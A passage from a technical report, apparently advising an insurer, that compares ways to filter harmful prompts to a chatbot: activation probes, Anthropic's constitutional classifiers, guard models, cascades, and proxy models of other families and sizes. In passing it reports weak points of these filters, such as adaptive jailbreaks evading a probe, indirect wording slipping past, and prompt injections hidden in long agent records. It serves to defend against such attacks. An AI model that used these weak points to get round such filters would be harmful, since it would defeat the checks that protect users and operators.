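| Probe on averaged activations | about 0.1% | below 0.6% |

The figures for added compute are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

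### How large a separate filter would have to be

Because compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, a separate filter for a hypothetical serving model with 400 billion parameters would need between 8 and 36 billion to match the better probe, and about 100 billion to match the retrained layer. The team's summary uses the lower end of the range for the probe. The insurer can't make this calculation for its chatbot because it doesn't know the serving model's size, but it could certainly run an open model with 8 billion parameters. The estimates may be too high, since the team notes that longer training would have improved the smaller classifiers.

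The best filter in the study was a separate classifier as large as the serving model, so access to the serving model isn't what made these filters accurate. Running that classifier takes as much compute as running the serving model. The probe and the retrained layer do well because they use a large model's activations with little extra compute. On synthetic prompts like those in training, the retrained layer had about the same error as classifiers that were much smaller, and its advantage appeared only on the less familiar test prompts. A small proxy filter could therefore do well in its builder's own tests but worse in use.

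Part of this test resembled a proxy setup. Red-teamers had drawn harmful answers from Claude 3.5 models with 2,500 of the prompts, but the probes read the activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model. The published scores combine these prompts with the rest, so the effect of this mismatch on recall is unknown. Both models come from Anthropic, and all the separate classifiers belong to the same family as the serving model, so the study tests the effect of size but not of family.

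### What sharing the computation saves

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated how many arithmetic operations different filters would add for each token that Llama-3.3-70B processes:

| Filter | Added operations per token |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations that Llama-3.3-70B has already computed | 16 thousand |
| Separate Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion |
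| Separate Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion |
| Separate Gemma-3-27B | 55 billion |
| Separate run of Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion |

The probe uses about a millionth of the compute of the separate 8-billion-parameter model. A proxy filter saves none of this compute. If the insurer uses Llama-3.1-8B as its proxy, the filter needs 16 billion operations per token whether the insurer trains a probe, retrains the final layer or fine-tunes the whole model.

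A developer has a strong reason to stop at a probe, because any better filter takes far more compute. The insurer has to run the proxy's forward pass anyway, so it might as well try fine-tuning the whole proxy, which takes more compute to train than a probe but about the same to run. The main exception is when the insurer wants several separate checks, because probes can share one forward pass.

### A probe backed by a second model

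Anthropic's first generation of these filters, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The company trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what is not. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

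1. A linear probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every conversation, including the answer as the model writes it.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the conversation to a separate classifier, which the team fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.

The final score for these conversations combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

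Suppose the probe's logit is 2 and the system blocks any conversation with a final score above 0. If the classifier's logit is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the conversation continues. If the classifier's logit is 1, the final score is 1.55 and the system blocks the conversation.

The team compared this system with three earlier designs. An "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and answer together. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

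| System | Compute, relative to the first design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

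The clearest result is the saving in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The refusal rate is also very low, at 0.05%, which would be 500 refusals on the insurer's million prompts, including any correct ones. However, the filter covers one narrow subject that policyholders hardly ever raise, and a filter for fraud and self-harm would receive far more innocent prompts close to its boundary. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the team's rebuilt version of the first design, which refused 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

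Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is weak evidence that the system is more robust than the single exchange classifier. If it were no more robust, a campaign with this many queries would still find at most one such vulnerability about 48% of the time. The campaigns are also harder to compare because they had different rules and the systems they tested guarded different models.

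Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), however, reports that a simpler probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten. Anthropic's probe may well do better because it reads every layer and was built with far more attack data, but the result shows that reading activations doesn't guarantee robustness.

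### What the second model adds

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested filters individually and in combination on about 7,000 red-team conversations, with each filter set to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. The probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, let through about 1.4% of attacks. That was fewer than a separate classifier about a third of Haiku's size let through, and almost as few as the Haiku classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the two separate classifiers did. The team chose the weights on the test data, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

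The reason seems to be that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes, since they agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two separate classifiers did. This doesn't establish that the serving model's activations contain something no outside model could provide. The probe differs from the Haiku classifier in both its method and the model it reads, and the team didn't test a probe on another large model, which might have complemented Haiku just as well.

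The live system sends a conversation to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score reaches the threshold, so the classifier can't catch attacks that score below it. Its main job is to clear harmless conversations that the probe has flagged. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated conversations go through. The probe can therefore use a much lower threshold than it could if every flag meant a refusal.

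A builder could copy this division of labour with two models of its own, though the first stage would no longer be almost free. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost per prompt is

C₁ + f C₂

A filter with a 1-billion-parameter first stage and a 27-billion-parameter second stage uses 2 + 0.055 × 55, or about 5 billion operations per token, when 5.5% of prompts are escalated. This is a third of the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model on every prompt.

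### Probes against prompted models

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with three Gemini models that they prompted for a verdict. They set the probes' thresholds by a weighted error, not at a fixed false-positive rate, but two pairs of filters happen to flag the same share of short, ordinary prompts:

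| Filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks caught | Jailbreaks caught | Attacks over several turns caught | Attacks in very long prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 91% | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 90% | 98% | 64% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 89% | 89% | 73% | 45% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 0.7% | 91% | 98% | 74% | 97% |

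An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In a very long prompt, the harmful part is outweighed by hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The sliding-window version therefore averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. This fixed most of the problem, but the sliding-window probe flagged 1.2% of very long harmless prompts, compared with 0.2% for Flash-Lite.

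On short prompts, the probes roughly matched the prompted models. The team writes that one probe outperformed all of them, but the results table shows lower overall errors for Flash (2.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.2%) than for any probe, though the margins of error are wide. The probes were also trained on 3,175 labelled examples, while the prompted models had only an instruction. A cascade that sent only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini.

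McKenzie and colleagues found a larger gap in favour of prompting. Their filters target "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice in an emergency, which overlap only partly with harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best separate language-model monitor caught 55%. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.916 for the probe and 0.929 for a prompted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, although an appendix gives 0.970 for what appears to be the same prompted monitor.

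A probe on the serving model's activations therefore does not necessarily outperform a separate monitor. When the monitor was a capable model with a good instruction, it did as well as the probe or better, and the probe's advantage was that it cost less to run.

### Filters from another family

Every separate filter in the Anthropic and Google studies came from the same developer as the serving model. No published study appears to make the full comparison the insurer needs. That comparison would require building the same kind of filter on the serving model and on a proxy from another family, training both on the same prompts, and measuring their recall on jailbreaks at the same low false-positive rate.

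An appendix to McKenzie et al. reports results for the same type of probe trained on the same data for three models. Its AUROC was 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the labels describe only the text, a Gemma proxy screening prompts for a Llama-3.3-70B chatbot would also score 0.913, just 0.003 less than a probe on the chatbot itself. But the paper doesn't report the Gemma probe's recall at a low false-positive rate, and its main experiment showed how misleading AUROC alone can be.

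*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared probes on Google's Gemma-4-31B with guard models from other developers. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, and set every filter to flag 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. The last column covers the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered at least once in eight attempts.

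| Filter | Indirect requests flagged | Direct | Blunt | Indirect requests that Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 45% | 94% | 99% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |

This comparison meets the conditions set out earlier for a fair test of reliability. With a margin of two percentage points, WildGuard passes against the attention probe on indirect and blunt requests but fails on direct ones, where it is six points behind. On the requests that Gemma would answer, three of the four outside guards beat both probes. Karne's explanation is that the serving model treats indirect wording as less harmful, and a probe on its activations inherits that mistake. The guards make the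 same mistake to varying degrees.

Combining filters helped much less in Karne's tests than in Anthropic's. With the total false-positive rate held at 1%, blocking whatever either filter in a pair flagged never did better than the best single filter, and averaging their scores did better for only one of 21 pairs. Anthropic trained its filters on one narrow subject and tested them on determined attacks, while Karne tested general-purpose filters on softened wording. A builder therefore shouldn't assume that a second model will always catch what the first one misses.

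The comparison may be unfair to the probes because Karne trained them on only 3,000 prompts, while the guards had their developers' training. Training can determine which filter performs better. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier that reads activations caught 31 percentage points more jailbreaks than a production guard model at a similar false-positive rate (3.7% and 3.0%), but the guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests, while the classifier caught 65%.

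Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, removed the difference in training data by training probes on 15 open models from four developers and text classifiers on the same prompts. One type of text classifier used a sentence-embedding model, a small model that turns a text into a single list of numbers, and had no access to the chat model. On reworded and disguised requests, probes that read the much larger chat model's activations at the last token of the prompt did about as well as these classifiers.

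Activations from just before the answer begins gave better results. With the threshold set so that the filter flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, the filter caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the model's own refusals. But its scores closely followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of the gain came from refusals that the automatic check had missed. A filter that mainly predicts refusals adds little protection, because the serving model would have declined many of the same prompts anyway.

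## Choosing the proxy's family

Suppose the insurer builds its filter on a Llama model and the chatbot turns out to run on Gemma. Whether that matters depends on what the filter requires the two models to share. A method, such as training a probe, may work on both if it is applied to each separately. The finished detector, with its learned weights and threshold, may work only on the model whose activations it was trained on. The two models may also respond differently to the same prompt, with one refusing and the other giving a harmful answer.

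A filter that looks for harmful requests only needs its detection method to work on the proxy, whichever model answers the user. Problems arise when the builder replaces the proxy with a model from another developer or copies a threshold from another study. The proxy does need to behave like the serving model if the filter uses the proxy's refusals or draft responses to predict what the serving model will do.

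### Retraining the same method

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained the same kind of detector on models from four families: Llama, Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen. It tracks how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer. For each layer, the pair computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless training prompts:

v ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

Here μ_harm and μ_safe are the average activations at the last token for the two groups, and *S* measures how much activations vary within each group. A new prompt's score at a layer is the cosine similarity between its activations and *v*, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 scores. The detector reduces these to seven numbers, such as the last score, the total rise and the share of layer-to-layer steps where the score rises. A very small neural network then classifies the prompt.

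If five layers gave scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.41, the score would rise in three of the four steps, or 75%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose in an average of 83% of steps for jailbreaks and 49% for harmless prompts. The pair report the same steady rise for harmful prompts in all four families, but they computed new directions and trained a new classifier for each model, and never tried one model's detector on another.

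The table shows F1 scores, with the false-positive rate on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset in the last column:

| Model | Average of eight test sets | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Alpaca requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 | 64.9 | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 | 63.6 | 6.1% |
| OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 | 74.6 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 | 62.7 | 4.6% |
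| Llama Guard 3, for comparison | 87.8 | 96.4 | 78.9 | not reported |

The method works on all four models, but the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the full method, OLMo2 scored 12 points higher than Qwen3 on ToxicChat. OLMo2 also came first by three points with each of the two simpler methods in the study. One of those scored 84.7 on OLMo2, the same as the full method on Qwen3.

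The paper claims that the detector beats every guard model on WildJailbreak whichever model it runs on, but the results show this only for OLMo2. The reported false-positive rate of below 1.5% is an average that includes code and maths problems, which the detector never flagged. At the rates for the Alpaca requests, which are closer to the insurer's traffic, the detector would falsely flag 29,000 to 61,000 of every million harmless prompts.

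### Moving a finished detector

A finished detector can fail on another family even when its method works there. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token at each point in a prompt. They took the activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, converted them into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer, and computed the entropy:

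H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%.

The team then measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall through the prompt. One of its measures was Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

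Harmful prompts had a stronger downward trend than harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, but a stronger upward trend in Gemma. The third row of this table shows what would happen if a builder set the direction on Llama and used it for all three models. Gemma's value in that row is 1 minus its published AUROC, because its score is reversed.

| AUROC of Kendall's τ | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
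|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in harmful prompts | downward | downward | upward |
| With the model's own direction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| With Llama's direction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Own direction, against harmless look-alikes | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

A builder who checked only Llama and Qwen would have concluded that the direction was universal. Nikolenko and colleagues write that they did no model-specific tuning, but they estimated the direction for each model from data. They also warn that further fine-tuning could change the direction, so a new release of the same proxy needs checking too.

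The last row shows a separate problem. When the harmless prompts came from a set designed to resemble harmful requests, all three detectors ranked them above the harmful ones more often than not. Even with the correct direction, this signal might flag a policyholder who asks how investigators recognise a staged accident and pass one who asks how to stage one.

A threshold can also fail when the direction is right. Suppose a builder has a score on which harmless prompts average 0.00 and harmful ones 0.30, both with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 0.10. The builder sets the threshold at 0.26, then replaces the proxy and keeps the threshold. These invented figures show two ways that could go wrong:

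| Proxy | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.5% | 66% |
| Replacement with higher scores | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5.5% | 92% |
| Replacement with reversed scores | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

The replacement with higher scores separates the two groups exactly as well as the original, and raising the threshold to 0.36 would restore the original error rates. The builder can find that threshold using only harmless prompts. Until the builder raises the threshold, the insurer would get about 55,000 false flags per million prompts instead of about 5,000.

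The reversed replacement is more dangerous because it looks normal. On the insurer's million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the filter would catch almost none of the harmful ones, but total flags would fall only from about 5,300 to 4,700. The builder would notice the failure only by testing the filter on prompts known to be harmful.

Models from one developer can also differ this much. The hand-written openings that worked well for Prefix Probing on Qwen2.5-72B did worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B.

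Attention Tracker flags a prompt injection when the proxy's attention moves away from the original instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, say that they test whether its threshold is portable. But they selected attention heads separately for each model and reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a threshold set on one family works on another. They do show how the same procedure performs on five models:

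| Test set and source of the heads | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 9B | Phi-3 mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, heads from synthetic examples | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentDojo, heads from synthetic examples | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| AgentDojo, heads from AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

All five models look like good proxies on the short deepset prompts. Most do little better than guessing on AgentDojo, where the injections are hidden in long, structured records like those software agents retrieve, such as bank data. Gemma seems to be the exception in the second row, but its score falls to 0.53 in the third, where Phi-3 leads. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a family.

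They also found that in Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of the heads put more attention on the instruction when an AgentDojo injection was present. Attention Tracker discards such heads because it assumes that attention to the instruction falls. Their own method gives every head a learned weight, which can be positive or negative. Its AUROCs on AgentDojo were 0.88 to 0.97 when it was trained on AgentDojo, but averaged only 0.62 to 0.65 when it was trained on other data. A builder who wants to screen uploaded claim files would probably need to train the method on claim files, using the chosen proxy's attention.

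Software bugs can cause failures that look like differences between families. Each family has its own chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message starts and ends. The original Attention Tracker code added a second start marker for some models, which shifted every token one position from where the code expected it. Kawasaki and Lee corrected this before running their tests. After changing proxies, a builder should check that the code still measures the intended part of the prompt.

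### Do two models behave alike?

Filters that inspect a proxy's answers carry a different risk, because model families may write harmful answers differently. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained detectors on one model's outputs and tested them on another's. The models were small and included distilgpt2, an old model with little safety training. The detectors estimate whether an output is harmful by counting its words and short phrases, giving more weight to rarer ones.

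| Trained on outputs from | Tested on outputs from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

The detector worked best between two Qwen models, as one might expect, but the differences between the other pairs are very uncertain. The paper counts only four harmful outputs from Gemma, so in a test on Gemma, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25, which is most of the gap between 0.82 and 0.52. The paper also used simple rules rather than human reviewers to label outputs as harmful.

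The detector seems to have learned a writing style. Phrases such as "start by" and "here are" raised an output's score, and none of the 50 phrases that raised it most named a harm. Two Qwen models are probably more alike in style than a Qwen model and a Gemma model are. The study therefore supports retraining draft-reading classifiers when the proxy changes, but it doesn't show whether the same prompts get harmful answers from both models.

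In the draft-model experiments at Purdue, which measured that more directly, the share of jailbreaks that worked on both models varied widely between pairs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and found that jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with very similar internal representations. This fits their hypothesis that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text. The insurer can't use this finding to choose a proxy, because measuring similarity requires the serving model's activations.

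Research on detecting machine-written text offers a loose analogy. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2-0.5B to score text from six much larger models, four of them closed, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The detector's AUROC differed by 3 to 7 points between open and closed models. This gap doesn't show how much using a stand-in lowers AUROC, because the detector used the same stand-in for all six models.

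Changing the stand-in model had an effect of similar size. With the newer Qwen3.5-0.8B, overall AUROC fell from 83.4% to 78.1%, although recall at a 5% false-positive rate stayed at about 58%. Evidently, a small model can find useful signals in text from models it can't access. But recognising who wrote a text is a different task from recognising a harmful request, so we can't predict from these figures how well a proxy filter will work.

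### Choosing when the family is unknown

The advice in this part is inference from the results above, not a tested procedure.

If the filter looks for harmful requests, the insurer doesn't need to guess the chatbot's family. It can train the same method on proxies from two or three developers, set each to the same false-positive rate, and keep the one with the highest recall on prompts labelled under its own policy. The differences between OLMo2 and Qwen3 suggest that this comparison is worthwhile.

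If the filter relies on the proxy's behaviour, the insurer can compare each candidate's refusals with the chatbot's. It needs test prompts that the supplier permits, including plainly worded requests that its policy allows and others that it forbids. Jailbreaks aren't needed. Because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, the insurer should send each prompt more than once. Luo and Gowda suggest about three attempts, since more revealed few further harmful outputs in their tests.

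Suppose the insurer sends 200 prompts and records the more common response to each:

| | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate refuses | 30 | 20 |
| Candidate answers | 10 | 140 |

The two agree on 170 prompts, or 85%. That sounds high, but a candidate that never refused anything would agree on 160, or 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model refuses. For this candidate, *p*ₑ is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, so κ is 0.57. For the candidate that never refuses, κ is 0.

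The candidate with the highest kappa isn't always the best choice. If the filter inspects drafts, close agreement is mildly reassuring, though two models that agree on plain requests may still respond differently to jailbreaks. Other filters, such as Prefix Probing, measure how strongly the proxy leans towards refusing. With perfect agreement, such a filter would mostly flag prompts that the chatbot refuses anyway, so the proxy would be nearly useless.

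The added effect of such a filter comes from the 20 prompts that only the candidate refuses. If the insurer's policy forbids 16 of them, the proxy would catch 16 harmful requests that the chatbot answers and wrongly flag the other four. The insurer should therefore compare candidates on those two numbers.

The chatbot's refusals may also come from a supplier's filter or system prompt, so a close match doesn't identify the model's family. The insurer would also have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier might have changed the model.

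Combining proxies from different families would make the filter less dependent on any one guess about the serving model's family. If the filter blocks every prompt that either proxy flags, the insurer can set each proxy's false-positive rate to 0.25%, which keeps the total at or below 0.5%. The insurer could instead average the proxies' scores, after replacing each score with the share of harmless prompts that score lower on the same proxy. Without that step, the proxy whose scores vary more would dominate the average.

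Adding a proxy from a second family is more likely to protect against a bad first choice than to improve on a good one. In Karne's tests, combining two filters almost never beat the best single filter. Two proxies with 8 billion parameters each use about as much compute as one with 16 billion, so the insurer should check that the pair catches more harmful prompts than a single larger model would.

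## Choosing the proxy's size

The size a proxy needs depends on how the filter uses it. A proxy that judges prompts has to work out what the user is asking and apply a policy, which larger models tend to do better. If the filter inspects draft answers instead, the proxy can be far smaller, because it only has to write the draft and a separate guard model judges it.

### General models as judges

On standard tests, a judge with about 70 billion parameters is only slightly more accurate than one with 8 billion. Yang and colleagues asked general models of several sizes whether each prompt was harmful. These are their average F1 scores over five test sets:

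| Family | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | not tested | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3 | 85.0 | 85.9 | not tested |

Llama gained 3.8 points, but Qwen2.5 gained nothing beyond 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B matched Qwen2.5-72B, a previous-generation model nine times its size. Replacing an old proxy with a newer one of the same size may therefore help as much as moving to a much larger one.

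Prefix Probing, which scores how strongly the proxy leans towards refusing, shows a similar pattern. With the larger model, its F1 rose from 82.6 to 84.3 for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen3. Without a cache, scoring a prompt took 0.03 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 seconds with the 70-billion-parameter version. A builder who moves to a larger model in the same family can probably keep the same openings, since those found on a small model also worked well on larger ones, though openings found on a large model worked less well on smaller ones.

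### Guard models in several sizes

The averages for general models mix plain requests with jailbreaks, so they could hide a larger gain on one of the two. Guard models give a clearer picture because developers publish scores for each test set. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes. In this table of F1 scores, the first two rows come from Yang and colleagues and the others from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025):

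| Test prompts | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in English (HHI) | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| English set with many jailbreaks (WildGuardTest) | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Real user prompts in English (ToxicChat) | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| RTP-LX, English | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| RTP-LX, average of 30 less common languages | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

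In English, scores improve little beyond 4 billion parameters. The 8B model never beats the 4B model by more than half a point on these sets. All three sizes score about nine or ten points lower on the jailbreak set than on plain requests, and using the largest model barely narrows that gap.

Size matters much more in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, which covers 40 languages, increasing the proxy's size from 0.6B to 8B adds 1.9 points in English but almost 12 in the 30 less common languages, and four of those points come from the step from 4B to 8B. An insurer with only English-speaking customers could reasonably start with the 4B model, while one with customers in many languages has a good reason to pay for the 8B.

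OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two guard models that apply a written policy supplied by the builder. Both had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set, and the smaller one was slightly ahead on ToxicChat, with 79.9 against 79.3. On a harder test, a model had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The 120B model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the 20B model on 43.6%. gpt-oss-120b, which lacks the extra training as a guard, succeeded on 32.5%, so that training improved accuracy far more than a sixfold increase in size did.

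Other recent work mostly supports this. A 4B guard in *DT-Guard* (2026) had an average F1 of 88.6 on prompts, compared with 84.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B and 85.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, guards with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored between 67.8 and 68.3 when trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Training on five grades of harm instead raised all three scores to about 78. *UniGuard* (2026) found only marginal gains from 0.6B to 8B on kinds of safety check that the guards hadn't seen in training.

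The developers of these guards have an interest in showing that their training methods matter more than size, and the evidence is mixed. *TRACE* (2026) reports that, in its tests of reasoning models, larger guards consistently detected more than smaller ones in the same family. *PGuard* (2026) applied one training method to Qwen models from 8B to 122B and found that the benefit of size varied by task.

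Size is an even less reliable guide when comparing models from different families. ShieldGemma-27B scored 70.0 on the Qwen Team's English prompt tests, slightly below ShieldGemma-9B and 18 points below Qwen3Guard-0.6B. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, also found that ShieldGemma-27B did much worse than several smaller models, though some guards 23 to 90 times GLiGuard's size had higher average F1 scores than GLiGuard.

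More fundamentally, all these F1 figures depend on where the developer set the threshold, and changing it can reverse a ranking by size. Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", and the builder can treat them as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode). On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8B model led the 0.6B model by 87.1 to 82.6 in loose mode but trailed it by 78.9 to 79.9 in strict mode. None of these comparisons gives recall by size at a fixed low false-positive rate, which the insurer needs.

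The public scores may also understate how much size helps on a service's own traffic. Anthropic's smaller classifiers fell behind mainly on prompts unlike those in their training. GovTech's test prompts may have been of that kind for Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which caught only about half the attacks. The English results above suggest that the 8B version would have done only a little better, but the gap could be larger on unfamiliar prompts. GovTech did not report a result for the 8B version, so the insurer should try at least two sizes on prompts from its own service.

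### Why a very small model can write useful drafts

A draft model can be useful even if it would make a poor judge, because it only has to continue the text in roughly the direction the prompt sets.

Weak safety training can be an advantage in a proxy. A large chat model has learned to refuse many harmful requests, so it may produce a polite refusal or a safe alternative. A small model with little or no such training is more likely to comply, which makes the harm visible in its draft. This may be why jailbreaks written for large models carried over well to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, two of the smallest models that Cai and colleagues tested.

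The small model doesn't have to comply every time. As the earlier example with 20 drafts showed, the filter can work even if most drafts for a harmful prompt are safe, as long as drafts for harmless prompts are almost never unsafe.

Small size alone doesn't make a model comply. *SafeTune* (2026) gave 137 harmful prompts to four small models, three times each, and counted the prompts that drew harmful responses:

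| Model | Prompts with harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 102 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 8 |

Gemma and Llama are about the same size, but Gemma gave harmful responses to seven times as many prompts. The two models at the bottom of the table often refused outright. They may still work as proxies in Cai and colleagues' filter, which also counts a refusal as a sign of harm. The filter misses a harmful prompt when the proxy's draft is a harmless answer, such as off-topic rambling.

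To choose a draft model, the insurer could therefore measure what share of each model's drafts are either unsafe or refusals, first for prompts that the insurer's policy forbids and then for ordinary ones. It would compare models by the difference between the two shares, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the forbidden prompts and still be useless.

### When the serving model understands more than the proxy

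If neither the proxy nor the serving model can follow a prompt, the serving model is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer. The risk comes from prompts that only the serving model can follow. This risk can grow if a supplier upgrades the chatbot while the insurer keeps the same small proxy.

The strongest evidence concerns language. OpenAI tested its two guard models on academic multiple-choice questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the 120B model led the 20B model by 3.4 points in Spanish, 7.6 in Yoruba and 9.2 in Swahili. The questions test knowledge and comprehension rather than prompt classification, but the results suggest that a smaller model falls further behind a larger one in languages for which it had less training text.

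Better training data can close part of this gap. In early tests of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard that screens prompts, a version trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. After its developers added translations of only the harmful examples, the guard learned to associate other scripts with harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then translated matching harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages. Tests of a filter in another language also need harmless prompts in that language, because a filter that treats the language itself as a sign of harm can still have excellent recall.

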